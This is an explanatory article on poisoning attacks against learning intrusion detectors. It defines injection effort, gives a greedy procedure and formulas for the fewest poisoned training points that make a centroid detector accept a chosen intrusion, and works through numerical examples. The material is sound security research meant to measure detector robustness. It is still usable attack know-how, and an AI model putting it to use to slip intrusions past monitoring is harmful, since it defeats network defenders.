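# Causative integrity attacks on learning intrusion detectors: how many poisoned training points force a misclassification

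## Intrusion detectors that learn, and attacks on their training data

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a computer network or a single machine for signs of malicious activity and raises an alarm when it finds them. Many of these systems now use machine learning, so they learn what suspicious traffic looks like from examples instead of relying only on rules written by an expert. As networks change, the examples go out of date and the system has to learn again from more recent traffic, some of which comes from outsiders. An attacker who supplies suitable data can therefore cause the system to accept an intrusion that it used to flag. Researchers call this a causative integrity attack. One measure of a detector's resistance is the number of training examples the attacker must supply for the attack to succeed.

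### Signatures, anomalies and the decision boundary

Signature detection, the older method, compares traffic with a database of patterns from known intrusions and flags any match. It works well on documented intrusions but seldom catches a zero-day, which exploits a vulnerability that defenders do not yet know about. Slight changes to a known intrusion are also often enough to escape detection, according to BAE Systems' *THUTMOSE* (2016), the final report of a research project for the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

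An anomaly detector learns from benign traffic what normal behaviour looks like and flags whatever departs from it, so it needs no example of the intrusion in advance. BAE Systems concentrated on this kind of detector partly because recent and representative samples of malicious traffic are hard to obtain, which hampers any classifier that has to learn both benign and malicious traffic. The drawback is false alarms, since many unusual events are innocent.

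The detector first turns each event (a connection, say, or a web request) into a list of numbers called features, such as the duration, the bytes sent and the count of failed logins. The list is a feature vector, and one can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The trained model gives every point a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. In the centroid detector, about the simplest there is, training consists of averaging the n training points to get their mean, m. The score of a new point x is its distance from that mean:

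f(x) = ‖x − m‖, where m = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

The detector flags x if f(x) is greater than a set radius. The points it classifies as normal form a ball around m, and the surface of the ball is the decision boundary. A larger radius reduces false alarms but can let more intrusions go undetected.

Other detectors use models such as a hidden Markov model, which describes a sequence through unobserved states and the probabilities of moving between them. The model gives each input a probability, and the detector flags the input if that probability falls below the threshold. This threshold also sets a boundary, though one that is harder to draw. The position of either kind of boundary depends on the training data. For a centroid detector with a fixed radius, it depends only on the mean, which anyone who can add points to the training set can move.

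### Concept drift and retraining

Operators keep adding training points mainly because networks change. Concept drift is change over time in the data a model receives, which makes the model outdated. In *Online Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems with Explainable Concept Drift Detection*, Drago, Lorusso and colleagues list everyday causes: infrastructure upgrades, services that open or close, software updates, and employees who change their habits under a new company policy. Malicious traffic also changes because intruders vary their techniques.

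Costa, De Paola and colleagues (2025), in *A Concept Drift Stream Generator for Intrusion Detection Systems*, show what can happen to a detector that nobody updates. They rearranged a public dataset of enterprise traffic into two streams of 200,000 records, in which the kind of traffic changed at record 100,000. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on only the first 10,000 records. Its F1 score, which combines the share of intrusions found with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1, stayed above 0.9 until the change. It then fell to slightly above 0.5 in one stream. In the other, which had stronger drift, it fell to about 0.4 and recovered when the old traffic came back. The researchers had grouped the records to make traffic before and after the change as dissimilar as possible, so these results don't show how far the score would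 fall on an ordinary office network.

The remedy is to keep training the detector. The one that Drago and colleagues presented in February 2026 processes traffic in batches of 1,000 records and tracks which features its classifier relies on most. When that pattern shifts far enough, the system updates the classifier on new batches for a short period, then resumes monitoring. Experts have to label the records used in the update, so the system is designed to need few of them. On NSL-KDD, an older benchmark, the better of two versions needed labels for 5.4% of the records and reached a mean accuracy of 0.966, compared with 0.989 for the same type of classifier updated after every batch with all the labels.

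*Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) describes a detector that adapts without experts to label new traffic. A neural network compresses each record, and the detector measures how similar the result is to the average for normal traffic. It fits one bell curve to the similarity scores of normal training data and another to those of abnormal data, then gives each new record the label whose curve makes its score more likely. The system treats these labels, called pseudo-labels, as correct when it adapts, which it does only if a statistical test shows that new scores differ from old ones. In one experiment, the researchers trained the detector on 2007 traffic from Kyoto University, adapted it on data from 2011 and tested it on the years up to 2014. Across their datasets, it beat earlier adaptive systems, including ones that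 depend on manual labelling, by up to 11.72% in F1 score.

### What retraining gives an outsider

Researchers try to remove hand labelling because it is slow and expensive, but it also lets people check what the model learns. In a system that labels its own training data, a record that the current model classifies as normal can go into the next update as an example of normal behaviour, even if an attacker sent it. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) made the general point in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that a learner that trains continuously changes its prediction function by design, which gives an adversary the opportunity to shape the change.

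Expert labels limit an attacker's influence but do not eliminate it. An outsider who cannot get a malicious record labelled as normal may still affect when the system adapts. Drago and colleagues suggest adding a filter in future versions so that noisy or adversarial records do not bias drift detection.

An operator can also set an admission rule, which decides what new data may enter retraining. A natural rule admits only points that the current detector classifies as normal, and BAE Systems imposed this rule in the more realistic of its experiments. It keeps out crude attacks, but an attacker can still supply points that lie inside the boundary and well away from the centre. Once these have moved the boundary, points slightly farther out become admissible.

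Many detectors that store old examples retrain on them at every update, because a neural network that trains only on new data tends to forget what it learned before. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) explains that a single corrupted example in that store continues to do damage at each later update. *METANOIA* (2025) describes a detector that replays old scenarios for the same purpose, and acknowledges that replay makes the detector more sensitive to poisoned data.

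Attackers have used continuous learning in this way outside the laboratory. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe three incidents in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's filter. Somebody also submitted near-identical ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, which caused it to misclassify that ransomware family. All three systems were learning from material that strangers sent them, but none was a network intrusion detector.

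### Three axes for classifying attacks

Barreno and colleagues use "intrusion" for an action against a computer system and "attack" for an action against the learner meant to protect that system. Much of the security literature calls both "attacks", which causes confusion here because the two happen at different times and can involve quite different traffic. The attacker first corrupts the detector, perhaps with data that harms nothing else, and then carries out the intrusion.

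They then classify attacks on three axes.

- **Influence.** A causative attack alters training through the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and tries to discover something about the learner, for instance by probing it.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack results in intrusions that the detector classifies as normal. An availability attack produces so many errors of both kinds that the system is effectively unusable.
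- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one point or a small set of points. An indiscriminate attack has a looser goal, such as getting any intrusion at all through. Specificity is a continuous scale, and many real attacks would fall somewhere between the ends.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Make the detector accept one chosen intrusion | Cause enough errors to make the system useless for one person or service |
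| Causative, indiscriminate | Make the detector accept at least one intrusion, whichever it is | Cause enough errors to make the whole learner useless |
| Exploratory, targeted | Find an accepted intrusion among a few candidates | Find points that the learner misclassifies |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Find any accepted intrusion | (no separate entry) |

The first cell is the targeted causative integrity attack. The attacker picks a particular intrusion that the detector currently flags, called the target point, and supplies training examples, called injected points. The attack succeeds if the retrained detector classifies the target point as normal. BAE Systems chose this cell for the Air Force project because very little earlier research had addressed it, and set out to measure how many injected points each learning algorithm would withstand.

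### Evasion, false alarms and backdoors

In an evasion attack, the intruder leaves the learner unchanged and alters the intrusion until it falls on the normal side of the decision boundary. The taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues classes this as an exploratory integrity attack. Keeping the altered intrusion functional is difficult. *METANOIA* notes that, for detectors that read system logs, malicious actions have to look benign in the log and still achieve their purpose. In a targeted causative attack, the intrusion can stay the same because the boundary moves to include it. The attacker works instead on the injected points, which need no malicious function. Attacks on training are generally called poisoning, and Vassilev and colleagues distinguish them from evasion by timing, with poisoning in the training stage and evasion after deployment.

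Flooding a detector with false alarms is an availability attack. An attacker might, for example, train the detector to reject legitimate web connections until the administrator gives up and disables it. Vassilev and colleagues note that availability poisoning usually shows up in the standard performance figures because it degrades them badly. A change that affects one target point may barely change those figures. How local the change can be depends on the learner, though. A centroid detector cannot move its ball towards the target without leaving out part of the region it covered on the opposite side, and any normal traffic there will now set off alarms.

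In practice, it can be hard to classify an attack as an integrity or availability attack. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their detectors because sensor readings drift as the plant runs. Researchers have proposed an attack that imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during this retraining, so that real intrusions later go unnoticed. Vassilev and colleagues discuss it under availability poisoning, but by the 2006 definitions, letting intrusions pass as normal is an integrity violation.

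A backdoor attack also corrupts training data, but it depends on a trigger, a distinctive pattern that the attacker adds to some training examples so that the model associates it with a chosen class. The attacker later adds the trigger to an input to make the model misclassify it. The first published case, in 2017, used a small patch on images. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Once planted, a backdoor should work for any input that carries the trigger. The targeted causative integrity attack needs no trigger, but it changes the classification only of points that the boundary has moved past.

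### Natural and adversarial drift

Adversarial drift is the change in a model over successive retrainings caused by points an attacker injects. BAE Systems also calls it induced model drift. It can produce exactly the same model that natural drift would have.

A centroid detector might use a single feature, the megabytes that a machine sends out of the network per hour. If the mean of its training data is 40 and the radius is 20, it accepts anything from 20 to 60 and flags a transfer of 65. Suppose the company then adopts an online backup service, and the mean rises to 50 over some months. The detector now accepts 30 to 70, so a transfer of 65 passes. This is natural drift, and the detector has adapted as it should. But even if the company changes nothing, an attacker who wants to copy files out at 65 megabytes per hour could raise the mean to 50 by repeatedly adding traffic just under the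 current limit. The boundary and the verdict on 65 would be the same in both cases. The honest traffic changes only in the first case, but the detector receives honest and attack traffic mixed together.

Barreno and colleagues warned that gradual causative attacks "may be difficult to detect". An admission rule accepts only points that the current detector considers normal, so inspecting injected points one at a time reveals little. Each retraining also moves the boundary only slightly. Forbidding larger movements would not solve the problem. BAE Systems observed that its admission rule may also shut out natural drift unless that drift is slow. The rule has to admit slow changes in legitimate traffic, and a patient attacker can shift the training data at the same pace.

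A drift alarm detects that the data have changed but does not identify who changed them. In an adaptive detector, the alarm may even help the attacker. For example, the system of Mousavipour and colleagues responds to a detected shift by selecting the samples that best explain it and training on them with labels it generates itself.

*Online AutoML* (2026) tested poisoning against an online detector for networks of connected devices and checked whether alarms from EDDM, a common drift detector, coincided with the poisoned samples. No alarms coincided with label-flipping attacks, and few did when the attack added noise. In one noise setting with a poisoning rate of 0.4, the overlap was one alarm out of 24 for the ordinary model and one out of two for a model hardened by adversarial training. These results make EDDM a poor candidate for a poisoning alarm, but they do not measure how well it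 would detect slow adversarial drift, because the attacks were blunt, had no single target point and were not designed to move slowly.

A drift detector that uses machine learning gives attackers another target. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) examined such detectors alongside malware classifiers and found that attacks designed for the classifiers work differently against the drift detectors. They studied malware files, so the result may not hold for network traffic.

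## How injection effort is defined for one target point

Injection effort is the smallest number of injected training points that makes a retrained detector accept a chosen target point. It is defined for a particular learning algorithm, training set and target, so each intrusion a detector flags has its own injection effort.

Let S be the clean training set and I the list of injected points. The model trained on S and I together gives any point x a score g_I(x), with higher scores for more normal points, and accepts x if the score is above a threshold γ. At first I is empty and the target x₀ scores too low to pass. The injection effort is then

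E(x₀) = min |I| such that g_I(x₀) > γ and I is admissible

where |I| is the number of points in I. For a centroid detector, the score is the distance from the mean with a minus sign, and the threshold is minus the radius. Which lists are admissible depends on what the attacker can do.

### What the attacker can add

Studies of this kind make the contamination assumption that the attacker can insert points that the detector will use in retraining. BAE Systems tested two versions. In the looser one, the attacker can add any points, which could happen if the attacker had access to the training database or knew when the operator would collect the first training data. The stricter version adds an admission rule that each injected point must score above γ on the model trained on S and the points injected before it. The order of the injected points then matters, because a different model scores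 each one.

In both versions the attacker can add points but cannot delete or change existing ones. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) describes this as permission to append but not to write. Kloft and Laskov also assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current model throughout. They argue that security should not depend on keeping a method secret, and that anyone who eavesdrops on the protected application sees roughly the same innocent data as the detector. BAE Systems made the same assumption to represent the worst case for the defender. An attacker who knows less will need at least as many points.

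The retraining schedule also affects how many points the attacker needs. Barreno and colleagues define effort as the total number of attack points over all retrainings. They found that an attacker who places every point before a single retraining can shift a centroid detector only a limited distance, but repeated retraining removes that limit. BAE Systems had the detector retrain after every injected point.

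### The greedy procedure

BAE Systems measured effort with a loop that works for any detector that produces a score and a threshold.

1. Train the detector on the clean set and confirm that it flags x₀.
2. Among all the points x that the current model accepts, find the one that would raise the target's score most. In symbols, maximise g_{I+x}(x₀) − g_I(x₀) subject to g_I(x) > γ.
3. Add that point to I and retrain.
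4. If the new model accepts x₀, stop and record the size of I. Otherwise return to step 2.

The looser version of the contamination assumption drops the condition in step 2. BAE Systems ran the loop on many randomly drawn training sets and averaged the counts, so that no single sample determined the result.

The count is an upper limit on the true minimum, because the list gets the target accepted but a shorter one may exist. The loop is greedy, so it takes the best next point without considering later ones. It may therefore pass over a point that hardly raises the target's score now but would shift the boundary enough to make much more effective points admissible.

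Kloft and Laskov describe a detector that stores a fixed number of points and, whenever a new one arrives, discards the stored point nearest to it. A greedy attacker, who always takes the largest immediate gain, can leave some old points where no admissible injected point will ever displace them, and these slow the attack. The attacker does better to replace such points while it is still possible, even if that means less immediate gain.

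For a centroid detector that keeps all its data, however, Kloft and Laskov proved that the greedy attack is also the best over the whole sequence of injected points. Each point can move the mean by at most the radius divided by the new number of training points, wherever the earlier points lie, so moving it as far as possible at every step gives the largest total shift.

The search in step 2 can also overestimate the number of points needed. BAE Systems applied five search methods to the same centroid detector, with the same 1,000 training points and target. Placing each point directly on the boundary, in the direction of the target, took 545 points. Four general-purpose searches took 578, 604, 683 and 839. Using only the weakest search would have overstated the detector's resistance by 54%. General-purpose searches require no analysis of the algorithm, but they have to retrain the model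 to evaluate candidates. One ran for more than three hours on a task that the direct method finished in about half a second.

A greedy count does not guarantee that no shorter list exists. That requires a proof, and a number of points proved to be too few is called a certified minimum.

### An example by hand

For example, a centroid detector with one feature might have ten training readings with a mean of 0 and a fixed radius of 2. It flags only readings more than 2 from the mean, so it accepts anything from −2 to 2, inclusive. The attacker wants it to accept a target of 3 and so has to raise the mean to at least 1. The detector keeps all its data and retrains after each new point, and no legitimate readings arrive during the attack.

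Under the admission rule, the best injected point always lies on the current upper boundary, 2 above the mean. If the training set has N points, adding a point there raises the mean by 2/(N + 1).

| Injected point | Its value | New mean | New upper boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 0.182 | 2.182 |
| 2 | 2.182 | 0.348 | 2.348 |
| 3 | 2.348 | 0.502 | 2.502 |
| 4 | 2.502 | 0.645 | 2.645 |
| 5 | 2.645 | 0.779 | 2.779 |
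| 6 | 2.779 | 0.904 | 2.904 |
| 7 | 2.904 | 1.021 | 3.021 |

The target passes after the seventh point. Each step is smaller than the last because the training set keeps growing. Seven is the exact minimum, by Kloft and Laskov's result.

Without the admission rule, one point is enough. A reading of 11 brings the total to 11 over eleven readings, so the mean becomes 1 and the boundary reaches 3. With the rule, the attack needs seven times as many points in this example, but the factor varies widely between detectors. In BAE Systems' tests on a hidden Markov model, the rule raised the average effort by only about a half to two thirds.

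The number of points needed also depends on the retraining schedule. If the operator retrains only once, the original detector must accept every injected point, so none can exceed 2. Ten points at 2 then raise the mean to 1. A target of 4 would require a mean of 2, which no number of such points can reach. If the operator retrains after every point, the attacker can reach the same target by injecting more points.

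### Count, percentage and traffic share

The count, seven in the example, is how many points the attacker has to produce and deliver. It is the natural unit if each point takes resources to make or risks discovery, but it is a poor basis for comparing detectors trained on different amounts of data. With a hundred initial readings instead of ten, the same attack takes 66 points.

Dividing the number of injected points by the size of the original training set largely removes that difference, giving an effort of 70% with ten readings and 66% with a hundred. BAE Systems reported percentages because it found that the count for its hidden Markov model grew roughly in proportion to the training set. The denominator excludes the injected points, so the percentage can exceed 100. Seven points are 70% of the original ten readings but only 41% of the final seventeen. For efforts below 1%, the two ways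 of calculating the percentage give nearly the same result.

Traffic share (ν) is the fraction of newly arriving training data that the attacker controls. Kloft and Laskov model it by letting each new point come from the attacker with probability ν and from honest users otherwise. This unit lets one ask whether an attacker limited to, say, 5% of the traffic would ever succeed, and how long it would take. The worked example doesn't cover this case, because the attacker supplied all the new data, making ν equal to 1. Dividing the example's seven injected points by 5% doesn't give the answer either. If 133 honest readings had arrived along with the seven injected ones, the attacker's share would have been 5%, but the honest readings would also have pulled the mean back towards 0, and seven injected points would no longer have been enough.

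### Unreachable targets and moving thresholds

The injection effort is infinite when no list of admissible points succeeds. BAE Systems trained hidden Markov models on colours, each a sequence of three numbers from 0 to 255, and chose a yellowish green with the values 173, 255 and 47 as one target. If 255 never occurs in the training data, the model is likely to give it a probability of zero, and every sequence that contains it then scores zero as well. To raise that probability, the attacker would have to inject a colour containing 255, but the admission rule rejects any such colour.

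The target often scored zero in the experiment. The training values had a mean of 127 and a standard deviation of 30, so 255 was more than four standard deviations above the mean. The target's median score stayed at zero until the training sets reached about 24,000 points. When BAE Systems measured effort under the admission rule, it left out the training sets on which the target scored zero. The averages therefore cover only the cases in which the attack was possible, and they understate how well the rule protected the model. Reporting the proportion of unreachable cases alongside the average for the rest would avoid this problem.

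A target may be reachable even if the search fails. The greedy loop can stall when no single point raises the score, even though two or three together would.

A moving threshold causes a different difficulty. Many detectors recalculate γ at each retraining, for example so that a fixed percentage of the training data counts as normal. BAE Systems first used its general-purpose searches to find points that raised the target's score as much as possible. The score rose, but the threshold often rose almost as fast, and the detector kept flagging the target. The engineers then changed the search objective to minimising the gap between the threshold and the score, which worked better. Many of the points found this way worked mainly by lowering the threshold. The definition should therefore compare the target's score with the threshold after retraining, γ_I, rather than with the original γ.

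The movement can also help the attacker. Suppose the ten readings in the worked example run from −2 to 2, and the detector sets its radius to the distance of the farthest training point. The radius starts at 2, as before. An injected point at 2 moves the mean up to 0.18, farther from the reading at −2, so the radius grows to 2.18 and the upper boundary rises to 2.36. Two more points, each placed on the current upper boundary, move it past 3. The effort is three instead of seven, although the data, the starting boundary and the target are the same.

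An intrusion may also consist of several points. BAE Systems tested an overflow attack on a Microsoft web server that comprised seven packet payloads. A single flagged payload would have revealed the attack, so the team kept injecting points until the detector accepted all seven. For such a target, the condition in the definition applies to the lowest-scoring part.

### The breakdown point

Statisticians have a much older measure of how much bad data a procedure can withstand, called the breakdown point. In *The Breakdown Point*, Davies and Gather trace it to work by Frank Hampel in 1968 and 1971, and credit Donoho and Huber with the simpler finite-sample version in the early 1980s. *Breakdown and Groups* formally defines the breakdown point of an estimate calculated from n observations as k/n, where k is the smallest number of observations that someone would have to alter to push the estimate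 arbitrarily far from its original value.

The mean has a breakdown point of 1/n, because changing one observation enough can move it any distance. The median's breakdown point is about 1/2. Huber (1984) proved in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* that a broad class of robust estimators also reaches 1/2.

Injection effort differs from the breakdown point because the attacker adds observations instead of altering them, may have to satisfy an admission rule, and needs to move the model only far enough to include one target. A high breakdown point therefore does not guarantee a high injection effort. Suppose the detector in the worked example uses the median as its centre instead of the mean, still with a fixed radius of 2. If five of the ten readings are −1 and five are 1, the median is 0. A single injected point at 2 makes the median 1, and the detector accepts the target at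 3. If all ten readings are 0, the attacker needs ten points. The median's breakdown point is 1/2 in both cases. With the mean as the centre, the attacker needs seven points in either case. The median limits how far a minority of the data can move the centre, but within that limit the centre can jump across a gap in the readings.

Hampel wrote of the breakdown point that "different needs require different definitions", and considered it a flexible tool to adapt to each problem. Injection effort can be seen as one such adaptation, which replaces an unlimited error with a specific target.

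### The malicious error rate

Computer scientists have also proved limits on how much corrupted data any learner can tolerate. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, considered a learner that has to find a rule for telling positive examples from negative ones. With probability β, each example it receives is one that an adversary has chosen freely. The adversary knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. The learner should produce, with high probability, a rule whose error rate is below ε, whatever the distribution of the honest examples. Kearns and Li proved that for nearly every class of rules this is possible only if

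β < ε / (1 + ε)

For 90% accuracy, ε is 0.1 and the adversary must control less than about 9.1% of the examples.

The proof relies on two rules that the adversary makes indistinguishable. Suppose that event u is positive and event w negative under rule A, and the other way round under rule B. Under either rule, whichever of the two events is positive makes up a fraction ε of the honest positive examples. If A is correct, the adversary uses the fraction β of positive examples it controls to present w as positive. Among the positives, u then appears with frequency (1 − β)ε and w with frequency β. If B is correct, the adversary presents u instead, and the two frequencies swap. They are equal when β = (1 − β)ε, which gives β = ε/(1 + ε). The adversary treats the negative examples in the same way. The data then look identical under both rules, so a learner that chooses either rule will have an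 error of ε if the other is correct.

A learner can reduce its error by answering at random on disputed events. Under the Kearns and Li limit, rules that always give the same answer to the same input cannot have an error below about β/(1 − β), where β is the fraction of examples the adversary controls. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, constructed a learner whose randomised rules have an error as close as desired to half that limit. If the adversary controls 9.1% of the examples, the best possible error falls from 10% to 5%.

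The malicious error rate resembles traffic share more than a count, because every example has the same chance of coming from the adversary. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts this adversary with a "nasty" one, who sees the complete dataset before choosing which examples to corrupt. The nasty adversary can remove the most important honest examples, but the attacker in the Air Force experiments could not.

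Neither model gives an injection effort. The Kearns and Li limit covers all learners and the worst possible distribution, while injection effort describes a given learner trained on given data. The limit also concerns average error. Kearns and Li point out that a learner can in effect ignore extremely rare examples, because they contribute almost nothing to that average. If the target makes up one in a million intrusions, accepting it adds a millionth to the error rate on intrusions. A detector could therefore meet a strict bound on its overall error and still accept the target.

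## The cost of moving a centroid detector when the attacker supplies all new data

Researchers can calculate how many points an attacker must inject to make a centroid detector accept a target, because the detector is just a mean and a fixed radius. For most other detectors, they can only estimate this number by running a search. If the centroid detector keeps all its data, the number grows exponentially with the target's distance outside the boundary, but it grows only in proportion to that distance if the detector holds a fixed number of points and drops one whenever a new one arrives.

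Both results assume that every new training point comes from the attacker. Legitimate traffic arriving at the same time makes the attack harder and makes some targets impossible to reach.

### Where the model came from

The first analysis grew out of a system for catching email viruses. In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) recalls that the system's designers at Berkeley never considered that their training data might contain malicious examples. Nelson set out to calculate what such examples could do. The email system enclosed normal data using a one-class support vector machine, which Nelson replaced with a ball around the mean because the ball was simpler and easier to analyse. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, trace the analysis to Nelson's 2005 master's thesis and a 2006 paper by Nelson and Joseph.

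Working intrusion detectors also use this model. Kloft and Laskov treat two well-known ones, PAYL and Anagram, as centroid detectors, each with its own distance measure. The method's main attraction is speed, since a parallel implementation can process more than 3 gigabits of traffic per second.

The radius stays fixed in all these calculations. Kloft and Laskov defend this as realistic, because operators usually set the threshold by hand after looking at false alarms.

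### Relative displacement

Let m₀ be the mean before the attack, r the radius and x₀ the target point. Let a be the arrow of length 1 that points from m₀ towards x₀. After i injected points the mean has moved to mᵢ, and the relative displacement is

D = (mᵢ − m₀) · a / r

The dot product keeps only the part of the movement that is towards the target. Dividing by r expresses this distance in radii, so detectors with different scales can be compared.

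The target starts at a distance ‖x₀ − m₀‖ from the mean, and the detector accepts it once that distance has shrunk to r. If the mean moves straight towards the target, the displacement the attacker needs is therefore

D = (‖x₀ − m₀‖ − r) / r

which is the target's distance beyond the boundary, divided by the radius. A target at D = 0.1 lies just outside the ball, and one at D = 1 lies twice as far from the mean as the boundary does. In the earlier worked example, with a mean of 0, a radius of 2 and a target of 3, the attacker needed D = 0.5.

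### The best place for an injected point

Suppose the detector holds N points with mean m and the attacker adds a point x. The new mean is m + (x − m)/(N + 1). The admission rule accepts only points inside the ball, so x = m + b for some step b no longer than r. The displacement then rises by

(b · a) / (r(N + 1))

The attacker can choose only b. The product b · a is the length of b's projection onto the line from the mean to the target, which cannot be longer than b itself. Since b has length at most r, the product is also at most r, and it equals r only when b has length r and points directly at the target. The best injected point is therefore m + ra, where the line from the mean to the target crosses the boundary.

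A point in that position raises D by 1/(N + 1). The mean stays on the line from m₀ to the target, so the same direction is best at every step.

Kloft and Laskov point out that because the proof uses only averages and dot products, it also applies to detectors that first map their data into another space with a kernel function. This mapping lets a simple ball describe a complicated region of the original data. However, there may be no real input that corresponds to the ideal point in the new space, so the attacker has to use one that maps near it. The calculated number of poisoned points is then too low, which is the safer error for a defender.

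### The cost when the detector keeps all its data

A detector that starts with n points and never discards any has n + k points after the kth injection. That injection contributes 1/(n + k) radii, so after i injections

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)

Each term 1/(n + k) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/t between n + k − 1 and n + k. Adding up those areas gives

D ≤ ln(n + i) − ln(n) = ln(1 + i/n)

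and solving for i gives the cost:

i ≥ n(eᴰ − 1)

This lower limit is close to the number of points the attack needs. In the worked example, with ten readings and D = 0.5, the limit is 6.49 and the attack took seven points. With a hundred readings, the limit is 64.9 and the attack takes 66.

The number of points the attacker needs grows exponentially with distance because each injected point enlarges the training set, so later points move the mean less. Each radius of movement requires enlarging the set to about 2.7 times its current size. Starting from 1,000 points, the first radius takes about 1,718 injected points, the second another 4,671 and the third another 12,696. After the first radius, most of the points in the set are the attacker's own.

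### Fewer retrainings than injected points

The formula applies to a detector that retrains after every point. If the operator instead retrains once a night, the attacker has to deliver points in batches. Barreno and colleagues worked out how best to divide the points over a given number of retrainings, T.

All the points in a batch go to the same place, the boundary as it stands at that moment. If a batch enlarges the training set from Mₜ₋₁ to Mₜ points, the displacement rises by

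1 − Mₜ₋₁/Mₜ

A single batch, however large, always moves the mean by less than one radius. A large early batch brings the mean closer to the target at once, but its points stay in the training set and reduce how far a later batch of the same size can move the mean. A small early batch reduces later moves less, but it uses one of the limited number of moves for little progress.

The best compromise is to enlarge the training set by the same factor each time. The ratios Mₜ₋₁/Mₜ multiply together to n/(n + i) however the attacker divides the points, and positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The total cost is then

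i = n[(1 − D/T)⁻ᵀ − 1]

provided that T is greater than D. Nelson derived this by treating the problem as one of stacking T blocks so that they lean as far as possible over the edge of a precipice. There, too, the weight of each block affects how far the others can reach.

With 1,000 original points, two retrainings and a target at D = 1, the attacker should inject 1,000 points before the first retraining and 2,000 before the second. Each batch doubles the training set and moves the mean half a radius. Injecting 2,000 first and 1,000 second would move the mean only 0.92 radii, and injecting 500 first and 2,500 second would move it 0.96.

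The table gives the total for other cases, again with 1,000 original points and the best division, rounded to whole points.

| Retrainings (T) | D = 0.18 | D = 1 | D = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | impossible | impossible |
| 2 | 208 | 3,000 | impossible |
| 10 | 199 | 1,868 | 34,401 |
| 100 | 197 | 1,732 | 20,029 |
| No limit | 197 | 1,718 | 19,086 |

Infrequent retraining is a strong defence against distant targets but a weak one against near ones. At D = 0.18, an attacker limited to a single retraining needs only 23 extra points. As T grows, the number of points required falls towards n(eᴰ − 1) but never below it, so it still grows exponentially with D even if the attacker has unlimited time.

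The main formula in Barreno and colleagues' 2006 paper looks slightly different because it assumes that the attacker supplied every point in the training set. The minimum is then ((T − 1)/(T − D)) to the power T − 1, with a limit of eᴰ⁻¹. Under this assumption, the first injected point alone moves the mean by a full radius, and the formula is useless for any target within D = 1. The paper notes this weakness, since an attacker's target may well lie near the boundary, and addresses it with the version that includes initial training points.

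### The price of a long memory

A detector that is hard for an attacker to move is also slow to adapt to changes in honest traffic. If it has stored a million records, a thousand new ones barely shift its mean, whether they come from an intruder or from a change in how the company works. Nelson acknowledged that this considerably reduces the model's usefulness. Kloft and Laskov went further, arguing that keeping all past data defeats the purpose of a detector that learns as it goes. They therefore analysed detectors with a fixed window, which hold n points and remove one whenever they admit another.

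The simplest version removes a copy of the current mean. The new mean is m + (x − m)/n, the same update as before except that the divisor no longer grows. The best injected point is still the one on the boundary in the direction of the target, by the same argument, but each one now contributes 1/n radii however many came before it. After i points

D = i/n

and the cost is nD. The attacker's earlier points no longer get in the way, because the detector forgets old data as fast as it takes in new data. Kloft and Laskov called this result "surprisingly pessimistic" and concluded that the detector cannot count as secure against an attacker who supplies all the new data.

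### Which point to remove

A detector that stores its points individually can choose which one to drop. Kloft and Laskov considered four removal rules.

| Rule | What leaves the window | Gain per injected point, in radii |
|---|---|---|
| Average-out | A copy of the current mean | Exactly 1/n |
| Random-out | A stored point chosen at random | 1/n on average |
| Oldest-out | The point that arrived first | 1/n at first, then more |
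| Nearest-out | The stored point closest to the new one | Depends on the number of dimensions |

In expectation, random removal gives the same result as average-out, because a randomly chosen point lies, on average, at the mean. A particular attack can be somewhat faster or slower by chance.

Removing the oldest point is probably the most natural rule for a system that must keep up with a changing network. Kloft and Laskov gave no separate proof for this rule, but argued by analogy that the result for average-out still holds because the point to be removed is again fixed in advance, whatever the attacker does.

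The attack is more dangerous than the analogy suggests. The first points to leave the window are the original honest ones, which average out at the original mean, m₀, if they arrived in no particular order. When the mean has moved D radii towards the target, the attacker places the next point one radius beyond it. Each new point therefore replaces one that lies, on average, 1 + D radii behind it, and the displacement rises by (1 + D)/n. As long as honest points remain in the window, the attacker needs about n ln(1 + D) points. With a window of 1,000, reaching a target at D = 1 takes about 693 points under this rule, compared with 1,000 under average-out.

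### Why removing the nearest point does not help

Nearest-out looks like a better defence. Each injected point displaces only the stored point nearest to it, so the attacker's points should mostly displace one another, and the honest points on the far side of the ball should stay and hold the mean in place.

To attack this rule, the attacker must consider which stored point each possible injection would remove. Each stored point has a Voronoi cell, the region closer to it than to any other stored point, and an injection anywhere in that cell removes the point. The displacement then rises by the distance from the old point to the new one, measured along the line to the target and divided by nr. The attacker finds the best position in each cell that the admission rule allows, then picks the cell with the largest gain. This requires solving one optimisation problem per stored point, which standard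 software can do. Nobody has a formula for the total number of injections needed, so Kloft and Laskov measured it by simulation.

They drew 100 training points from a bell-shaped distribution in 2 to 100 dimensions and set the radius so that the detector would flag 0.1% of normal points. They then chose a random direction, injected 500 points and averaged the displacement over ten runs. The displacement grew linearly in every case. Its rate of growth rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of dimensions and levelled off once there were more dimensions than training points. In low dimensions, nearest-out resisted the attack about as well as a detector that keeps all its data, but in high dimensions it did worse than average-out.

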